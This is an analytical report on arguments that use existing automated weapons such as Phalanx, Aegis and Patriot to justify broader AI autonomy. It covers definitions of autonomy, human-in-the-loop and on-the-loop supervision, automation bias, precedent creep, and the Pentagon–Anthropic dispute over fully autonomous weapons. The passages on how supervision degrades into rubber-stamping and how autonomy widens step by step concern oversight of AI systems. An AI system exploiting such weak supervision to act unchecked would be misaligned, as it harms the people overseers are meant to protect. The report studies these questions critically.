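# Arguing from existing automation to broader AI autonomy

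## What machines already decide, and the words for it

The argument from existing automation is the inference that it is acceptable for a machine to act on its own because another machine already does something similar. People use it in debates about how much freedom to give artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons policy, medicine, driving and, more recently, offices where software agents send messages and change code. In this report, the precedent system is the automated machine already in use that the arguer cites, and the proposed system is the newer or broader machine whose autonomy the arguer wants to justify.

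The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that U.S. warships carry as their last defence against missiles, is a common choice of precedent. Suppose a crew has switched its Phalanx to automatic. The gun's radar picks up an object low over the water and closing fast. The computer calculates the object's speed and course, classifies it as a threat, turns the barrels towards it and opens fire without anyone on the ship approving the shot. The gun stops when the radar shows that the object has broken up.

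A crew has very little time to respond to an incoming missile. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about six seconds. The gun can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. U.S. destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* noted, which would leave a crew perhaps 45 seconds. Whatever mode the Gravely's crew had chosen that night, these short times explain why a navy would want a gun with an automatic mode.

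Taken alone, the Phalanx shows little about any other machine. It shows that one navy lets one machine fire at a certain sort of object, close to the ship, when there are only seconds to act. Anyone who extends the example to a drone over a city, or to a software agent with access to a company's bank account, has to claim that the two machines are alike in the ways that matter. Often the claim is just that both are "autonomous", and that word causes much of the trouble with these arguments.

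### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation means that a machine does some observing, deciding or acting that a person would otherwise do. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches on the boiler. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each case. Cruise control and a driverless taxi both automate part of driving, but the taxi has more autonomy because it sets its own speed, picks its lane and pulls out into traffic, while cruise control holds the speed a driver has set.

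Whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action, while with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. The U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system can work either way with the same radar and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Army air defence systems, explains the difference. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it.

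An operator may do nothing for a bad reason, such as automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. An operator who has seen a thousand radar tracks labelled correctly will be inclined to accept the next label without checking it, even when it is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, argued in April 2026 that this bias, together with short decision times, turns supervision on the loop into rubber-stamping. That is too sweeping a claim about operators, but the worry behind it is sound, because someone who never seriously considers stopping the machine isn't really supervising it.

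Hawley uses "brittleness" for a machine's inability to handle unusual or ambiguous tactical situations reliably. For example, a program that sorts aircraft into friend and foe by speed, height and the coded reply from a transponder might do well for years, then misclassify a friendly jet whose transponder is broken. A person with time and experience might have noticed that the jet was flying home along a friendly route. Brittleness and automation bias make each other worse, because operators trust the machine most after a long run of easy cases, but need to correct it in the unusual ones.

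### Autonomous in what respect?

Autonomy has several dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

An argument from existing automation must first establish which functions the machine performs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and cease-fire, which separate systems usually performed before. The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that can search, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. Other machines perform only some of these functions. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses software to find objects of interest in drone video but does not fire on them, and ARI says people then decide what to do about them.

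The environment matters as much, because telling targets from everything else can get harder even when the automation stays much the same. Few harmless objects fly at a warship at several hundred miles an hour, just above the waves. But the Navy has since adapted Phalanx to defend against rockets, artillery and mortars on land, as Naval Sea Systems Command reports. The current version can also engage helicopters, drones and small fast boats, and a small fast boat may belong to a fisherman.

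Weapons also differ in how long they operate after the last human decision. A Phalanx engagement is over in seconds, some munitions search an area for hours, and a sea mine can wait for months. This matters because circumstances can change in that time, as when a ship leaves, another arrives, or a ceasefire begins.

An operator's chance to intervene depends on both the controls and the time available. A stop button is little use if the operator has three seconds to understand the situation and press it. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. The exemption is sensible for a gun facing a missile six seconds away. By including it, ARI also concedes that for some defences the human decision has to come earlier, when the crew chooses the mode.

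Whether a sea mine is more autonomous than a Phalanx depends on the dimension being compared. The mine does almost nothing except sense a ship and explode, but it may do so months after anyone last thought about it. The Phalanx does nearly everything itself, but only for a few seconds and with its crew aboard. Calling two systems autonomous without specifying the dimension therefore doesn't establish how they compare.

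### Four weapons and the people around them

ARI lists four kinds of weapon that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. They differ a good deal in what they leave to people.

Phalanx, which the Navy tested at sea in 1977 and put into production the following year, is the most self-contained. In automatic mode, it runs the whole sequence from search to cease-fire. The crew decides whether to turn the gun on, whether conditions justify the automatic setting, and whether to order it to hold fire. They make these decisions before a missile arrives, based on what they know about nearby traffic.

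Aegis is the combat system of U.S. Navy cruisers and destroyers. It links a powerful radar to computers and missile launchers, so it protects a much larger volume of air than a gun can. It detects and tracks many objects at once, ranks them as threats and helps to match weapons to them. People can make the firing decision themselves, or they can enter criteria in advance and let the system fire at whatever meets them. In the second case, the human judgment lies in choosing the criteria and deciding to switch them on. In 1988, an Aegis cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner.

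Patriot does similar work from the ground, against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. The Army first fielded it in January 1984. Its computer detects and classifies objects in both operating modes, and in automatic mode it also starts the engagement. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for a person in the loop. People choose the mode, bring in outside information about who is flying where, apply the rules of engagement, and can abort a missile in flight. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's actions. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

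Radar-seeking missiles home in on the signals that an enemy radar sends out. Usually a pilot fires one at a radar whose position is already known, and the missile steers itself to the target. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, is launched towards an area, where it circles until its seeker picks up a signal of the right type, and then it dives on the source. Its crew chooses the area, the moment of launch and the types of radar to attack, but does not choose the particular radar or need to know beforehand that it is there.

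### The U.S. definition

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ..." The definition explicitly includes weapons that operators can override. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

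The classification depends largely on the term "specific target group". A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as one, but a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not. The directive names no weapon, so classifying the Phalanx means applying this wording to how the gun works. In automatic mode, the crew has chosen a type of target, roughly "anything that behaves like an incoming missile", and the gun picks the individual object. That makes it autonomous, even though it has a stop button. Patriot is also autonomous in automatic mode, but it is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode, where an operator authorises each target. A missile fired at a known radar is semi-autonomous too, since the directive puts "fire and forget" weapons in that class when crews use tactics that make the chosen target the only likely one in the seeker's view. The Harpy, sent to hunt for any radar of a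 given type, looks autonomous.

Weapons from the late 1970s and the 1980s therefore meet a definition that the Pentagon first issued in 2012. (The original said "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The later version dropped "human", which changed little because it defines an operator as a person.) The definition also covers weapons that nobody has built, because it describes what a weapon does without specifying its technology. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, nonetheless finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that the definition name battlefield software that selects targets and directs other weapons, arguing that the lethal decision is moving to that software.

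The directive's wording may change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. On 23 September, after that deadline had passed, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still discussed revision as one possible remedy.

Other careful writers define autonomy differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates the U.S. definition with a human "out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons, though the directive's own glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems that give people no ability to intervene, and calls loosely supervised systems "near-autonomous". So a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous under the directive but near-autonomous in Hawley's terms. Because writers count different systems as autonomous, two papers from the spring of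 2026 can seem to contradict each other. The Congressional Research Service writes that lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development, while ARI calls autonomy in lethal systems a half-century-old reality.

The mismatch leads to bad arguments. An advocate may use the broad sense to show that autonomous weapons have served for decades, then switch to the narrow sense and conclude that unsupervised weapons are nothing new. Critics can make the reverse mistake by applying a fear about weapons that nobody can call back to a gun with a crew standing beside it.

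### Written rules and trained models

Most of the older systems also follow engagement rules that engineers wrote, a property the definition ignores. A simplified rule is that the gun fires if an object is within a set range, closing faster than a set speed, and on a course that will bring it near the ship. The same input gives the same output, and after an accident an investigator can trace which condition led to the shot. A trained model instead gets its behaviour from a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples, and no line of code states the resulting rule. ARI warns that such models can fail without warning on inputs unlike their training data, and gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small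 changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, so the effects of retraining are also uncertain. A general-purpose model, the kind behind today's chatbots and AI agents, is a trained model that can do a much wider range of tasks. The same model can summarise a report, write a program and operate other software, and it takes instructions in ordinary language.

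The older kind of system can still be unsafe. Readable code did not prevent the loss of the two aircraft over Iraq, and a written rule is brittle in the way Hawley describes, since it covers only the situations its programmers thought of. A general-purpose model can often make sense of a situation that nobody foresaw, which is a large part of its appeal. But its good record is weaker evidence of how it will perform for the next user. Engineers can list the inputs that lead a Phalanx to fire and test the gun across most of their range. Nobody can write out that list for an agent that reads a company's email and acts on what it finds, because the inputs include anything a stranger might put in a message.

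## The argument from existing automation, premise by premise

Someone who points out that the Navy already has guns that fire by themselves has stated a fact and left the listener to work out what follows. Written out in full, the argument from existing automation has three premises:

1. The precedent system already does X without a person deciding each case.
2. That is acceptable.
3. The proposed system is like the precedent system in every respect that made it acceptable.

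Therefore, the proposed system's autonomy is acceptable.

Suppose X is opening fire, the precedent is a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the proposed system is a drone that searches a town for armoured vehicles and attacks the ones it finds. The factual premise is that the gun fires without anyone approving the shot. The acceptance premise is that a navy does nothing wrong by allowing this. The likeness premise is that whatever makes this acceptable for the gun is also true of the drone. Anyone who grants all three premises has to accept that the drone may fire without approval too, so a critic needs to say which premise is false.

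### What each premise needs

The factual premise is mostly easy to establish for the Phalanx. But the argument depends on what people let a machine do, and speakers tend to cite its capabilities instead. If Aegis crews almost always make the firing decision themselves, the system's automatic setting has hardly been used and is a weak precedent. The best evidence would be operating records that show how often crews used the automatic mode, against what targets, and what they could see and stop at the time.

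The acceptance premise needs more support than the fact that people accept the Phalanx gun, because they may accept it out of habit. The reasons for accepting the Phalanx are fairly clear: there are only seconds to act, few other things approach a ship the way a missile does, and the people who chose the automatic setting are aboard and may die if the gun doesn't fire.

The likeness premise depends on these reasons, because an arguer who never says why the Phalanx is acceptable hasn't said what the drone would need to share with it. The drone shares rather little with the Phalanx. A tank parked in a town seldom forces a decision within seconds, and the streets around it also hold buses, ambulances and tractors. The drone's crew may be many miles away, with no view of the street. The drone might still be justified, perhaps because artillery would kill more bystanders, but that is a new reason,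 which the Phalanx example doesn't support.

Speakers usually leave the likeness premise unstated and imply it by calling both systems "autonomous". The premise also covers limits that an advocate wouldn't think to list. The Phalanx is acceptable partly because it can't, for example, follow a target inland or travel to the next town after a software fault. These limits reduce the damage a mistake can do, and the drone doesn't have them.

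### Four conclusions from the same facts

People draw at least four conclusions about broader AI autonomy from the existence of weapons like Phalanx and Aegis: that it is not new, that it is permissible, that it is safe, and that nobody can stop it. The three premises above support only the claim that it is permissible. The other claims need different premises, but speakers who have established one claim often treat the rest as established too.

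Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, a company that makes autonomous drones, aircraft and submarines. At the TED conference in April 2025, an interviewer asked Luckey whether AI in weapons raises a fundamentally new set of questions. Luckey replied that for thousands of years people have built tools that separate the design of a weapon from the moment of violence, and gave pit traps, spike traps and anti-ship mines as examples (Luckey, 2025, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*).

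Whether that shows the autonomy is not new depends on which description of the weapon matters. A pit trap and a modern drone both fit "a device that harms someone without a person choosing the moment", so the drone is nothing new by that description. Pit traps are irrelevant if the description is "a machine that uses a trained model to pick out a human being". Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that autonomous drones killed people probably for the first time two years earlier, when ten of them struck a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and at least two combatants died. That can be right only if sea mines and similar weapons don't count. The disagreement with Luckey is therefore more about which features matter than about history. ARI accepts that autonomous weapons are decades old but calls the use of modern AI in a wider range of settings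 "categorically new". These two claims are consistent because they describe different things.

One writer's statements can also seem to conflict. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) wrote of lethal autonomous weapon systems that "they do not generally exist today". In March 2026 he told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "basically 40 militaries" had deployed autonomous weapons systems since the early 1980s. Militaries had such weapons well before 2016, but Horowitz was using a narrower term then. Anyone who quotes either line as evidence for the factual premise should say which term it uses.

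To show that the autonomy is permissible, an arguer needs the moral premise that the reasons justifying the old system also apply to the new one. Someone can accept the facts and still hold the opposite view. Jonathan Horowitz (a different Horowitz), in *Should autonomous drones be banned by international agreement?* (2026), calls the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons "a fact" and then argues for a ban. His position is consistent, because a practice can be both common and wrong. Luckey's own test at TED was to go "problem by problem" and ask whether a use of force is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it. That test is sensible, but the long history of pit traps doesn't show that a weapon passes it.

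A claim of safety based on an older system requires a record of how often that system failed and a reason to expect the new one to do no worse in its own surroundings. Years in service are a poor substitute for that record, because a machine can spend most of them switched off. Luckey did not cite precedent when he defended the safety of AI fighter jets in a May 2026 interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). The interviewer had quoted Henry Kissinger's fear that nobody can tell what will happen when such aircraft meet. Luckey answered that engineers can build verifiable software that responds the same way every time. He added that a destroyer's heat, outline, emissions and wake make it impossible to mistake for a fishing boat, and said he would bet his life on it.

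This is at least the right kind of argument for safety, because it concerns the machine in question, but it leaves a lot open. Software that always responds the same way can be wrong the same way every time. A destroyer is also about the easiest ship to recognise, so a small armed boat among fishing boats would be a better test. To his credit, Luckey also told the audience not to trust an arms seller on this and to ask the people in the military who have to use the aircraft.

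Luckey also argued at TED that nobody can stop autonomous weapons. His reply to journalists who warn against opening Pandora's box is that it "was opened a long time ago" with missiles that seek out the radars of air defence launchers. He also cited Aegis, which can fire on targets "totally autonomously", and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming mortars, missiles and drones. In his view, critics want to put everything back in the box, but "the whole point of the allegory is that such cannot be done."

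The first half works as a reply to the journalists, because machines have already fired by themselves (though radar-seeking missiles are usually only semi-autonomous). The second half needs a further premise, that governments can't restrict or withdraw a weapon once it is in service. A Greek myth doesn't support that premise, and the history of anti-personnel land mines is evidence against it. Armies had used these mines for generations before governments agreed a treaty banning them in 1997, and more than 150 states now belong to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left, so the ban is far from complete, but many countries did give up a weapon they already had.

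Autonomous weapons may prove harder to limit. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations on them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States. The failed talks are much better evidence for Luckey's pessimism than the age of the Aegis system. They show that two powerful governments can hold up a consensus process, but this is a diplomatic obstacle and could change.

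Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* contains a milder version of the same step. It observes that a robot vacuum cleaner has nearly enough technology for a bad autonomous weapon and that militaries have gone much further, then says the "remaining question" is where to put the guardrails. Calling this question "remaining" implies that whether to build such weapons is settled because somebody has built them. ARI draws a different lesson from this progress, arguing that Congress should set limits early because weapons programmes acquire constituencies and forces come to depend on what they have.

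### Horowitz's narrower claim

Michael Horowitz uses the same history more cautiously. He spent part of the Biden administration overseeing the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, and the March 2026 interview came out during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. He drew a conclusion from the 40 militaries about writing rules, telling Schneider that it is hard to say what AI shouldn't do in weapons without "inadvertently wrapping in all of these existing weapons", most of which he thinks are good to have.

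In October he and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, extended the point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. Their history runs from a light-chasing "electric dog" in 1916 to the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns in the 1980s. They argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, because a yes-or-no classification groups very different machines together. They also complain that the Senate's draft defence bill has dozens of pages of detailed rules on AI and autonomous weapons when few people understand how much autonomy is already in service.

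This argument assumes that the wording of a proposed rule covers the old weapons and that losing or hampering them would be a real disadvantage. It doesn't need the likeness premise. The worry grows if the old and new weapons are unlike, because a rule written for one would then restrict the other for no good reason.

On 4 September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which gives readers a text to check the claim about wording against. Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Sari notes that the reference to capability significantly widens the scope. The Phalanx can engage helicopters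 and boats with people aboard, so the description, read literally, covers the gun even while its crew has it in manual mode.

The negotiators knew about the problem. The same group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". In a statement on the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* page, the chair of the talks listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points. Horowitz is right that a careless rule could catch the Phalanx. But describing a weapon doesn't ban it, and drafters can write an exemption, as ARI does for time-critical defences. The risk of catching old weapons by accident is a reason to draft carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving new weapons unregulated, and Horowitz doesn't say that it does. He thinks that large language models,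 the technology behind chatbots, aren't ready for use in autonomous weapons, even though the Phalanx has been operating since the 1980s.

### The case for arguing from precedent

The argument from existing automation can be a good one once its missing premise is filled in. Part of its appeal is consistency. Someone who says that no machine should ever fire without human approval, but who would keep the Phalanx, holds two views that can't both be right. The factual and acceptance premises are enough to refute an absolute rule like this, because a single accepted exception defeats it. Luckey was answering such a rule at TED, that one should "never allow a robot to pull the trigger".

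The critic can stop accepting the gun, drop the claim that such autonomy is never acceptable, or name a relevant difference between the gun and the proposed system. All three responses are respectable, and most serious critics name a difference. An appeal to consistency can't show that autonomy is acceptable in this case just because it is sometimes acceptable. It can also work against the advocate, since someone who is sure the drone is wrong and can find no relevant difference has a reason to reconsider the gun.

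Existing weapons also provide evidence from real use. They have had to cope with salt water, worn parts, cluttered radar screens and tired crews, and designers are bad at predicting how these will combine. Decades of use by dozens of militaries can expose faults that a laboratory would miss. But an advocate who cites this record has to include the failures. Luckey's list at TED included Aegis but left out Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that an Aegis cruiser shot down in 1988.

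The last point in the argument's favour is that a machine should be compared with what it replaces. Horowitz's standard is that a new weapon should be "as good as or better than existing weapon systems". Schneider suggested comparing a drone with a sleep-deprived soldier on a fifth cigarette, and Horowitz replied that if the drone hits its intended target more reliably, and a human remains accountable, the ethical objections are not very persuasive. That seems right as far as it goes, because a ban that led to the use of less accurate weapons would be hard to defend to the people they hit.

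The U.S. government has officially made a version of this argument. Its 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, "draws from existing State practice" to identify ways in which such technology could protect civilians. A later U.S. statement, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), gives examples that include munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of what an attack will do, and less need to shoot at once in self-defence. Of the statement's examples, only automated target selection and engagement involves a machine choosing what to attack. A munition that deactivates itself protects civilians because it stops being a weapon, so its success is little evidence that letting a machine pick targets would also protect them.

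Comparisons with older weapons can mislead in a similar way. Horowitz compares today's systems with the area bombing of the Second World War. The improvement is enormous, but much of it came from guidance. His history with Kahn includes Vietnam War bombs that steered themselves onto bridges people had already identified as targets. The accuracy of those bombs is not evidence that they could have chosen the right bridges.

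### Better than a land mine

A month after the TED talk, CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* quoted Luckey as saying that there is no moral high ground in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. He continued, "It's a question between smart weapons and dumb weapons." Luckey had made the same comparison in the TED interview, a minute or two before the remarks about Pandora's box.

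The argument from precedent and the land mine comparison are separate arguments, though they appear together and are easily confused. The first depends on the new weapon being like an old one that is acceptable, while the second depends on it being unlike an old one that is dreadful. The land mine comparison also conflicts with the appeal to history, because if long use were enough to make a weapon acceptable, ordinary land mines would be acceptable, and Luckey argues that they are not.

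A comparative argument for smart weapons needs two premises. The first is that the smart weapon does less harm than the dumb one at the same job, which can be tested by measuring both weapons' error rates under the same conditions. The second is that the army would otherwise use the dumb weapon. Luckey openly asserted this when he told CBS that the choice is not between smart weapons and no weapons. That may be true of an army that will mine the road regardless, but it is false of one that has given up mines.

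The argument also works only if the better weapon isn't used so much more often that total harm rises, a condition people rarely mention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dumb weapon hits the wrong vehicle in 10 of every 100 attacks and the smart one in 2. If the army makes 100 attacks either way, switching cuts the wrong hits from 10 to 2. But if the smart weapon is so cheap and convenient that the army makes 1,000 attacks with it, the wrong hits rise to 20. The army would also hit many more of the right vehicles, and someone would have to decide whether that was worth the extra deaths.

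A land mine is also a very low standard for judging an autonomous weapon. It can't see, and it stays armed after the soldiers have gone home. A weapon could easily do better than a mine and still do worse than a soldier with binoculars. If an army would otherwise have sent a patrol, it should compare the weapon with the patrol.

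## How one exception turns into a general permission

Luckey compares pit traps directly with AI drones, so a listener can see how much the two differ. The difference is harder to see when advocates argue in small steps. Suppose a navy accepts a gun that fires by itself at missiles. An air base then cites the gun when it asks for a laser that does the same to drones. A few years later, an army cites the laser when it asks for a weapon that hunts radars. By then nobody is discussing the gun or why the navy thought it acceptable.

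This is precedent creep, a chain of arguments from existing automation in which each newly accepted system becomes the precedent for a broader one. The problem is that the standard of comparison keeps moving. The army can justify its radar hunter more easily by comparing it with the laser than with the ship's gun, because the comparison with the gun would require it to explain why a weapon that searches for hours deserves the same trust as one that fires for seconds.

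### Creep, slopes and drifting standards

Function creep is similar but happens within a single system. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), uses the term for an almost unnoticed change in what a data system does that alters the system's character enough to be worth disputing. For example, Singapore's government launched the contact-tracing app TraceTogether in March 2020 and told users that the data would serve only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The power came from a general law on criminal evidence, so nobody had to justify police access by pointing to a similar app that already allowed it.

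A slippery-slope argument is a prediction, usually made by an opponent of a proposal. In the form that Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985) describes, the speaker concedes that the proposal may be harmless in itself but objects that it will lead to something worse. Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) examines how that could happen, using examples such as the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. A government that has registered every gun knows where to find them, so confiscation becomes easier, even if nobody claims that it resembles registration. Precedent creep is another way such a prediction can come true, but identifying it takes evidence that people argued from one accepted case to the next.

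The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe what she found at NASA, which she recounts in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's boosters, and the design allowed for no erosion of them. When the rings came back eroded from successful flights, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable, and came to treat more of it as normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and seven astronauts died. The standard for an acceptable seal had loosened while the shuttle's job stayed the same. In precedent creep, the machine and its task change, and every system may still meet the written standard.

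The gun, the laser and the radar hunter fit only the first description. They are three separate machines, their advocates cite past approvals and make no forecasts, and nobody is tolerating a fault.

### Six weapons, one change at a time

A chain like this can fail even when every step looks small, because similarity is not transitive. "Taller than" is transitive: if Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. But in a row of paint cards that runs gradually from white to black, each card can look the same as its neighbour even though the first and last are clearly different.

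Five conditions help make it acceptable for a ship's gun to fire by itself at missiles: nothing harmless moves like a missile, few bystanders are near, the gun waits for the target to come to it, simple measurements such as speed and course are enough to identify the target, and the target is a machine. Each row of the table removes one of these conditions.

| Weapon and target | Condition lost at this step | Original conditions left |
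|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | None | 5 |
| Ship's gun against aircraft | Nothing harmless moves like the target | 4 |
| Base laser against drones | Few bystanders are near | 3 |
| Loitering weapon against radars | The target comes to the weapon | 2 |
| Swarm against vehicles | Simple measurements identify the target | 1 |
| Swarm against people | The target is a machine | 0 |

An aircraft may be an airliner, and a base on land has a road and perhaps a town beyond its fence. The loitering weapon leaves to search for targets. The swarm needs cameras and a trained model to tell an armoured vehicle from a lorry, and in the last row it searches for people instead.

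Adjacent weapons in the table match on four of the five conditions, so an advocate can truthfully say at each step that the new weapon is much like the previous one. The first and last weapons match on none. Both still open fire without a person approving the shot, but that is the feature the argument is supposed to justify, so it can't also be the justification. The word "autonomous" refers to this same feature, which helps to explain why the word still applies to the last weapon even though the reasons for accepting the first no longer do.

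The table presents the chain favorably, because real steps change several things at once. Moving from the laser to the loitering weapon also stretches the time since the last human decision from seconds to hours, and it takes the crew out of danger. A later step can also restore a condition that an earlier one removed. A military radar's signal is more distinctive than an aircraft's track, so the fourth row arguably deserves a 3, though this doesn't strengthen the case for the last row.

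The likeness premise requires each system in a chain to match the one before it in every respect that matters. If they all did, the last system would match the first. But a chain held to this standard would stop at the second row, and it continues only because people accept near matches.

Small tolerances also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first weapon is a ship's gun, and reviewers approve each new weapon as long as it hits the wrong target no more than 1.5 times as often as the one before it. After five steps, the rate of wrong hits can be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 times that of the ship's gun, even though no reviewer agreed to an increase that large.

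The swarm may still be acceptable, but a case for it would have to be based on evidence about swarms, and the five earlier approvals would add very little.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented recent example is a contract dispute over Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, which U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The terms for the military's use always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August 2025 Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, took over its AI portfolio and began renegotiating the terms.

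Michael described the talks on a podcast in March 2026, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. One scenario involved Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would put some of its weapons in space. In it, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to pick out the target by eye. Michael said Anthropic offered an exception for that case, then another when he raised a drone swarm. He objected that "exceptions doesn't work" because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for in the next 20 years. By his account, the Pentagon then began to insist on "all lawful use".

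Both scenarios are strong cases for automation, and Michael gave good reasons for them. He said an automated shot in space is low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you," and he asked who could oppose a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones. His reasons resemble those for the Phalanx gun, and they don't apply to a swarm that searches a town for vehicles. But "all lawful use" covers such a swarm wherever the law permits it, and U.S. law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons.

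Michael used the two exceptions as evidence that any list of exceptions would be incomplete, not to claim that every lawful use resembles missile defence. The move to a general permission is therefore different from the steps in the table. It is more powerful than another such step, because once a contract contains a general permission, nobody has to show the supplier that the next use is like the last one.

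Anthropic disputes parts of this history. People familiar with the administration said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered the missile question by telling the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract language allowed "missile defense and similar uses." Michael stood by the story, telling Pirate Wires (2026) that 20 people in the room could confirm it. He also reversed the order of the scenarios there, putting the drones first. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official described an intercontinental ballistic missile instead of a hypersonic one.

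If Anthropic is right, the Pentagon never had to win an exception for missile defence, so missile defence can't be the first in a chain of exceptions. The court order records a sworn statement in which Michael places the remark about calling Anthropic at a meeting on 4 December 2025, but it doesn't settle who said what. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits.

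The order also gives a different sequence of events. It lists as undisputed that the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the demand grew out of failed attempts to list exceptions. It suggests that the Pentagon wanted the general permission from the start and used the scenarios to argue for it. The chain is therefore well documented as Michael's justification, but there is less evidence that the decision came about that way.

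In January, according to emails in the court record reported by The Next Web (2026), Michael told Amodei that the guardrails were "just not workable" and that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. But his own argument for the missile defence exception relied on that distinction, since its premise was that an interceptor only hits something that is attacking. Without the distinction, the exception has no natural limit. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the permission general by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

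Amodei refused the Pentagon's request for permission to use AI in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, but argued that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He thus rejected the likeness premise for now but allowed that it might hold later. Although the Pentagon was seeking this permission, Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." Michael was more open about wanting autonomy, and told Pirate Wires that a shield in space can't work without it.

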